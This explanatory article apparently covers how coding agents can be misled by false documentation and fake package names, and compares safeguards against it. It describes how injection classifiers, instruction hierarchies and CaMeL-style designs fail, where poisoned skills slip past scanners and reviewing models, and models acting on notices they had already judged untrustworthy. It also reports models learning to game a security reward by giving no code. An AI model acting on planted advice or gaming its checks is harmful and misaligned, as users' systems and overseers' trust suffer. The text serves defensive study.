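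If agents assume that famous sources are reliable, good small projects lose users, and attackers have more reason to imitate famous ones. Mistakes in a large vendor's manual also become more dangerous because nobody checks for them. An agent can avoid much of this by using reputation to decide how much checking a claim needs, then judging the claim by the result. A small project that passes should have the same chance of being chosen as a large one.

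### A procedure scaled to the stakes

1. Identify the exact claim that the task depends on, such as a function's default setting or the owner of a package, and work out what would happen if it were false.
2. If a mistake would be harmless and easy to undo, use the source closest to the product, match it to the installed version and continue. The project's ordinary tests are enough.
3. If the code will stay in the project or reach users, compare the advice with the library's own source and current documentation. Where security matters, write a test that the insecure version would fail.
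4. Before installing or running anything from outside, look up its exact name, its publisher and its history. Confirm the publisher through a route that doesn't begin on the page that recommended it, and read what the installation will run.
5. If sources disagree, trace them to their origins and count each origin once. Give almost no weight to pages that anyone could have planted, however many there are.
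6. If a check fails, or the agent can't make it and the action could expose secrets, spend money or cause lasting damage, don't go ahead. Use something the project already contains if it will do the job, or ask the user and explain what remains unconfirmed.
7. In the final answer, name the source, say what the agent checked and state any assumption it had to make, so that a reviewer knows where to look first.

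## Which safeguards catch false advice

An agent won't always follow such a procedure, so developers and users add safeguards that don't depend on its judgement of a source. The first defences inspect or label incoming text, the next is the model's own training, and the last check the code and commands the agent produces.

### Defences against injected commands

A page may pass through a classifier, a model trained to spot text that tries to give the agent orders. If the classifier flags something, the system blocks the page or removes the suspicious text. *CausalArmor* (2026) lists recurring problems with such filters: they can miss unfamiliar wording, perform worse on new subjects and formats, and remove text that the task needs. The last problem is particularly relevant to coding agents because installation guides consist largely of commands.

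Making the classifier more sensitive wouldn't help much against false advice. The detector DataSentinel gives a model a known instruction along with the outside text, and raises an alarm if the text overrides that instruction. As *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out, a false claim overrides nothing, so the detector raises no alarm. Another method, spotlighting, marks outside text to distinguish it from the developer's instructions. Marking cut the success rate of injected commands from over 50% to below 2%, but marking an insecure function as outside text doesn't make it secure.

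Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's order puts system messages first, then the application's developer, the user and finally tool output, which includes web pages and files. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let B be the responses that the higher-ranking messages allow, and C the responses that satisfy the next message down. The model may then choose from

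B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B if they don't.

If a user forbids new packages and a README includes an instruction to install one, the two instructions conflict, and the model ignores the README's. But if the user asks for a working payment library and a guide lists the wrong package, there is no conflict. Installing that package looks like a way to do what the user wanted, and a rule that puts the user's instructions first doesn't test whether the guide is right.

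Training GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions raised its average score for following the higher-ranking one from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. In a comparison of chat answers, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%. The benchmarks measure obedience when instructions conflict, so the gain may not carry over to rejecting false facts.

#### Separating the plan from the data

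CaMeL is stricter. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches tags to each value. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, the tags record which data and decisions influenced the value, and the software can check them against a policy before it takes a consequential step.

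Suppose a user asks an agent to install the package that a vendor's guide recommends. The program has three steps: fetch the guide, extract the package name and install the package. A command hidden in the guide can't add a fourth step that uploads the user's passwords, but the guide can still supply a false package name, which the program would extract and install. *SPA* (2026) describes the same problem with payments, where the agent follows the user's plan but sends the money to an account number that an attacker supplied.

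The design still limits the damage. The policy can block any package whose name came from an unverified page, or hold the installation until somebody confirms the name. The false name also can't change steps that don't use it. The protection is weaker for code. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude harm done through text, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document. An insecure function that the model copies into a program seems to fall under the same exclusion, because adding a function was already part of the plan.

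Coding work is also hard to plan in advance, because the next step often depends on an error message that hasn't appeared yet. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider a design for coding agents in which a separate model reduces all outside documentation to a formal list of functions and their inputs. This would keep out insecure examples, but it would remove all the other examples too, so the agent would lose much of what makes documentation useful. A false function name could still get through, because it could fit the format.

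### Secure-coding training and prompts

A model that has learned secure habits may correct a bad example instead of copying it. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, trained models in two stages. The model first learned from worked answers that stated the relevant security rules before giving any code. For example, an answer to a request to load a settings file would mention the danger of unchecked input and use the safe loading function. The model then wrote its own answers and earned a reward when they passed automatic checks, including a static analysis tool. Models learned that an answer with no code always counts as secure, so the researchers gave the full reward on secure-coding tasks only to answers that contained code.

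The table compares a 14-billion-parameter model before training with versions trained by PurpCode and by SafeCoder, an earlier method. Each figure is the percentage of answers that passed.

| Test | What it checks | Original model | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec | Security, by static analysis | 39.6 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| CyberSecEval | Security, by static analysis | 64.9 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
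| CWEval (Python) | Security and working code, partly by running it | 48.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 |

Both methods look almost completely effective on CodeLMSec, but on CWEval, where the code also had to work, SafeCoder did much worse than the original model and PurpCode only slightly better. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests the test had 25 tasks, so PurpCode's gain may be a single task. Some of the improvement on the other tests may come from learning to satisfy static analysis tools. PurpCode avoided the usual side effects. The model's general programming scores barely changed, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

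These tests didn't include poisoned reference material. The nearest evidence comes from *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), which changed the comments in programs that models had to complete. Comments that reversed the original security guidance lowered the share of SafeCoder's answers that a scanner judged secure from 89.0% to 80.6%. For SVEN, another method of steering models toward secure code, the share fell by about 13 percentage points from 93.7%. Security training seems to be less effective when nearby text recommends something insecure, though most answers still passed the scanner.

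A prompt takes fewer resources than training, but CodeGuarder's guidance and the general reminder in the study by Sun and colleagues reduced copying without stopping it. Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, then asked the models to act on them. A warning cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7% of cases, but it also cut the model's correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

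Just after rating a notice untrustworthy, the models still acted on it in 27% to 99% of cases. The notices had nothing to do with code, and the rates were probably higher because the user had directly requested the action. Still, if an agent labels a page as doubtful, the surrounding software should act on that label, because the model may ignore it.

### Static analysis

Static analysis inspects the code that resulted from the advice, so its findings don't depend on whether the advice looked trustworthy. For example, it can trace a file name from a visitor's request to the line that opens the file, and report if nothing checks the name on the way. It is fast and gives consistent results, so a company can run it on every change.

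What a scanner catches depends on its rules. It can't determine who owns a package or whether an employee should be able to read a particular record. It also tends to miss harmful setup that resembles ordinary setup. The scanner that caught 90.7% of the poisoned skills from Qu and colleagues missed the other 99, which looked like routine reports, settings or maintenance scripts. The model also failed to refuse 27 of those 99, so 2.5% of all the skills passed both safeguards.

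Of the skills the scanner missed, 27% also got past the model. It is unclear whether that is more than chance would produce, because Qu and colleagues don't say which model the figure refers to, and 27% is within the range of bypass rates they found for the full set of skills. The set contained only harmful skills, so the test can't show how many harmless ones the scanner would reject.

A clean scan of generated code can be misleading for a simpler reason, which is that code that doesn't work may have nothing for a scanner to flag. Tessa and colleagues compared the verdicts of CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, with tests that run the code and check both its function and its security:

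| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Passed function and security tests | Did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

PromSec repeatedly rewrites a program until a scanner finds no more faults, which may explain why it has both the best scan results and the most broken code.

The gap between the two measures, a factor of 7 to 21, would probably be smaller for current systems, because the base models were old and weak. One that SVEN uses solved only 14% of standard programming tasks at the first attempt before any security training. The study's summary figure for altered prompts, 3% to 17% secure and working code, is also doubtful, because it is partly based on a combined standard that supposedly required code to pass every scanner and every test. More code met that standard than passed the tests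 alone, which is impossible. Under the reversed comments, the rate was between 1.3% and 3.1% when measured by the tests alone.

### Tests

A test runs the code and compares the result with what the programmer expects. It catches advice that is simply wrong, such as a call to a function that no longer exists or an argument in the wrong place. Ordinary tests give little protection against insecure examples such as the log-file function, but a test written for the specific weakness can be very effective.

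A test can catch a weakness only if somebody thought to check for it. If an agent writes both the code and the tests after reading the same bad example, it may leave the same case out of both. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed set of security tests for the operations it uses most, such as logging in and opening files, and running them no matter who wrote the code. The main drawback is the time it takes to write and maintain the tests.

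Tests also come too late to stop malware that runs during installation.

### Package allowlists and pinned versions

An allowlist limits installation to packages that somebody has approved. Pinning fixes the exact version, usually along with a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the package's contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches and the installer stops.

These controls work well against false package names because they don't depend on detecting that the advice is false. An allowlist would have blocked the command that Eriksen found in 237 repositories, the vacant names in company documentation and the fake Solana replacements, as long as nobody had approved those names. It works the same way whether an attacker, a careless author or a model invented the name, and however many pages recommend the package.

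A list of approved packages moves the decision to whoever approves them. If that person checks only the guide that recommended a bad package, the package gets onto the list. The approver needs to confirm the publisher and history independently. The hash then ensures that later installations use the version the company accepted, but it doesn't show that this version was safe.

In the tests by Qu and colleagues, Codex wrote package settings into project folders, so a company shouldn't rely on a list of approved packages that a project file can override. An internal registry that offers only approved packages is harder to bypass, particularly if the network blocks access to other registries. A package list doesn't cover scripts downloaded directly from a web address in an install guide, so those need a separate restriction.

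None of this catches an insecure function that uses only approved packages. Pinned versions stay in place when a security fix comes out, so someone has to update them. Developers also have to wait while the company reviews a package they need. For a large company with many similar projects, the delay is probably worth it. A hobbyist trying out libraries may prefer a disposable environment without passwords.

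### Permission prompts and sandboxes

A permission prompt stops the agent before a sensitive action and asks the user to approve it. It can catch an installation that the user didn't expect or a command that reads a password file. The prompt is less useful when the action is part of the task. A user who asked for a payment library will see a request to install a package with a suitable name, and nothing on the screen shows that the vendor never published it.

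Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that users who are asked to approve downloads may start approving everything. They add that such a prompt doesn't cover a package that the agent names in its code and a developer might install later. A prompt would be more informative if it showed who published the package, when it first appeared and where the agent found the name.

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. It works even if the model and the user believe the false advice and the scanner misses it. If the sandbox contains no passwords and can't contact unknown servers, a malicious package has little to steal and can't send it to an unknown server. The restrictions also interfere with tasks that need passwords or wider network access, such as releasing a new version of a website.

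However, a sandbox doesn't check the meaning of what the agent writes inside it, so an insecure function can leave as part of the finished program. A settings file can too, as the changes Codex made to package settings show.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss restricting the agent to trusted documentation and code while it performs sensitive actions. This makes the agent less likely to read false advice, but also less useful for unfamiliar problems. Trusted sources can still contain mistakes, as the vendors' own llms.txt files did.

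### Review by a second model

A reviewing model can check for problems that a scanner has no rule for, such as a function that lets one customer read another's messages. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) measured how often models catch real faults at Airbnb. They collected vulnerabilities that the company had confirmed and fixed, then gave models either the change that introduced the fault or a copy of the code that still contained it. They did not tell the models what to look for or whether there was anything to find.

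| Model | Found in the change (40 cases) | Found in the existing code (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few cases, only the two largest gaps are clearly more than chance: GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 in the first column and Sonnet 4.6's lead over Opus 4.7 in the second. The instructions for reviewing changes told the models to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, which probably lowered the scores. Newer models may do better.

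For 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no findings. These failures occurred mainly on small changes, such as a different setting or an added dependency. False advice often results in changes like these, so a company could require the reviewer to investigate every new package and security setting, however short the change.

False advice can mislead a reviewer too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to judge vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions accompanied by notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Notes that falsely said a security check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False reports of a missing check didn't significantly lower accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

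General claims of safety seem to have less influence. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites another study in which comments saying that code had already been audited had no significant effect on eight models reviewing it. A specific note from a trusted tool may be more persuasive than a vague comment.

Telling the reviewers to be sceptical didn't reliably help in Liu and Gao's tests. A better method was to check each claim against the code in a separate request, then show the reviewer which claims had failed. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. For a second, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The extra requests take time and cost money, but they can be limited to claims that a security decision depends on.

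### Why a third reviewer adds less than expected

Companies often assume that if one reviewer misses a tenth of the faults, two will miss a hundredth. That is true only if their mistakes are independent. The tests by Qu and colleagues show what can happen when they aren't. In Claude Code, 13.5% of the poisoned skills got past Sonnet 4.6, 16.8% got past GLM-4.7 and 20.5% got past MiniMax-M2.5. With independent failures, the share that got past all three would have been

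0.135 × 0.168 × 0.205 ≈ 0.0046,

or about five of the 1,070 skills. In fact, 17 did (1.6%), more than three times as many.

Requiring all three models to accept a skill would still have reduced the number of harmful skills that got through by a factor of about eight compared with Sonnet alone, though multiplying the models' individual miss rates predicts a factor of 29.

Failures coincide because some bad examples are harder for everyone to recognise. Imagine 1,000 bad examples, of which 900 look suspicious and 100 look like routine work. Each of three reviewers misses 12% of the suspicious ones and 55% of the routine-looking ones, so each misses 163 overall, or 16.3%. Multiplying that rate three times suggests that about four examples will get past everyone. The correct number is

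900 × 0.12³ + 100 × 0.55³ ≈ 1.6 + 16.6 ≈ 18.

Nearly all of the 18 look like routine work. The numbers are invented but fit the pattern in the experiment. Only one skill led all three models to run its harmful code, which they all treated as ordinary Python setup.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same problem in a panel of nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so the exact figures may not apply to code. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

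effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, each judge adds a full vote. If r is 1, they all make the same mistakes and the panel is worth one vote. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes.

With that correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. The panel's majority decision was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

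Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family did not eliminate their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. Better reviewers may therefore miss fewer faults but more often miss the same ones.

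Evidence that a different model helps with software review is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and a different one found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. Song could not verify most records of the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

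Letting any one reviewer block a change catches the most faults, but a false alarm from any of them also blocks a good change. If each of three reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, together they reject between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A majority vote rejects fewer good changes but can overrule the one reviewer who noticed the problem.

Adding a different kind of check is probably better than adding a third similar model. A registry lookup can expose a nonexistent package that every model accepted, and a test can exploit a weakness that every reviewer overlooked. *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that static analysis combined with checks by other models contributed more to security than larger models alone.

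### Human review

A human reviewer may have information that no tool has, such as which payment package the company chose last year or who is supposed to have access to a database. Reviewers are therefore well placed to question an unexpected dependency, but they are less reliable at finding a missing line in a function that works, especially when they have hundreds of lines to read.

Human review can fail even after someone has found the fault, as when developers dismissed correct warnings about the insecure file server. AI assistance may add to developers' false confidence. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite an experiment in which developers who used AI assistants introduced more security faults and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those developers were writing code rather than reviewing it, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

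A company can use reviewers' time better by showing them new packages, changed settings and security-sensitive code first. If the agent names its source for each one, the reviewer can open the original documentation instead of judging whether the code looks familiar.

### Matching safeguards to the advice

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "Partly" means the safeguard catches some cases but is not reliable enough to use alone.

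| Safeguard | Insecure code example | False package name | Harmful command or setting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected commands | No | No | Only if it resembles an injected order | Loss of useful text |
| Ranking instructions by source | No | No | Only if it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction | Slightly worse chat answers |
| Separating plan and data | No | Yes, if the policy blocks unverified names | Blocks steps outside the plan | Less flexible agent |
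| Secure-coding training and prompts | Partly | Little evidence | Little evidence | Possible loss of working code or good examples |
| Static analysis | Known patterns | No | Partly | False alarms |
| Tests | Yes, if a test targets the fault | Only if installation fails | Usually too late | Time to write them |
| Allowlist and pinned versions | No | Yes, unless approved by mistake | Package installation only | Delays and late updates |
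| Permission prompt | No | If the user checks the publisher | If the user recognises the danger | Interruptions |
| Sandbox | No | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Restricted access |
| Second model | Partly | If it looks up the name | Partly | Computing and false alarms |
| Human review | Partly | If the reviewer looks up the name | Only before it runs | Staff time |
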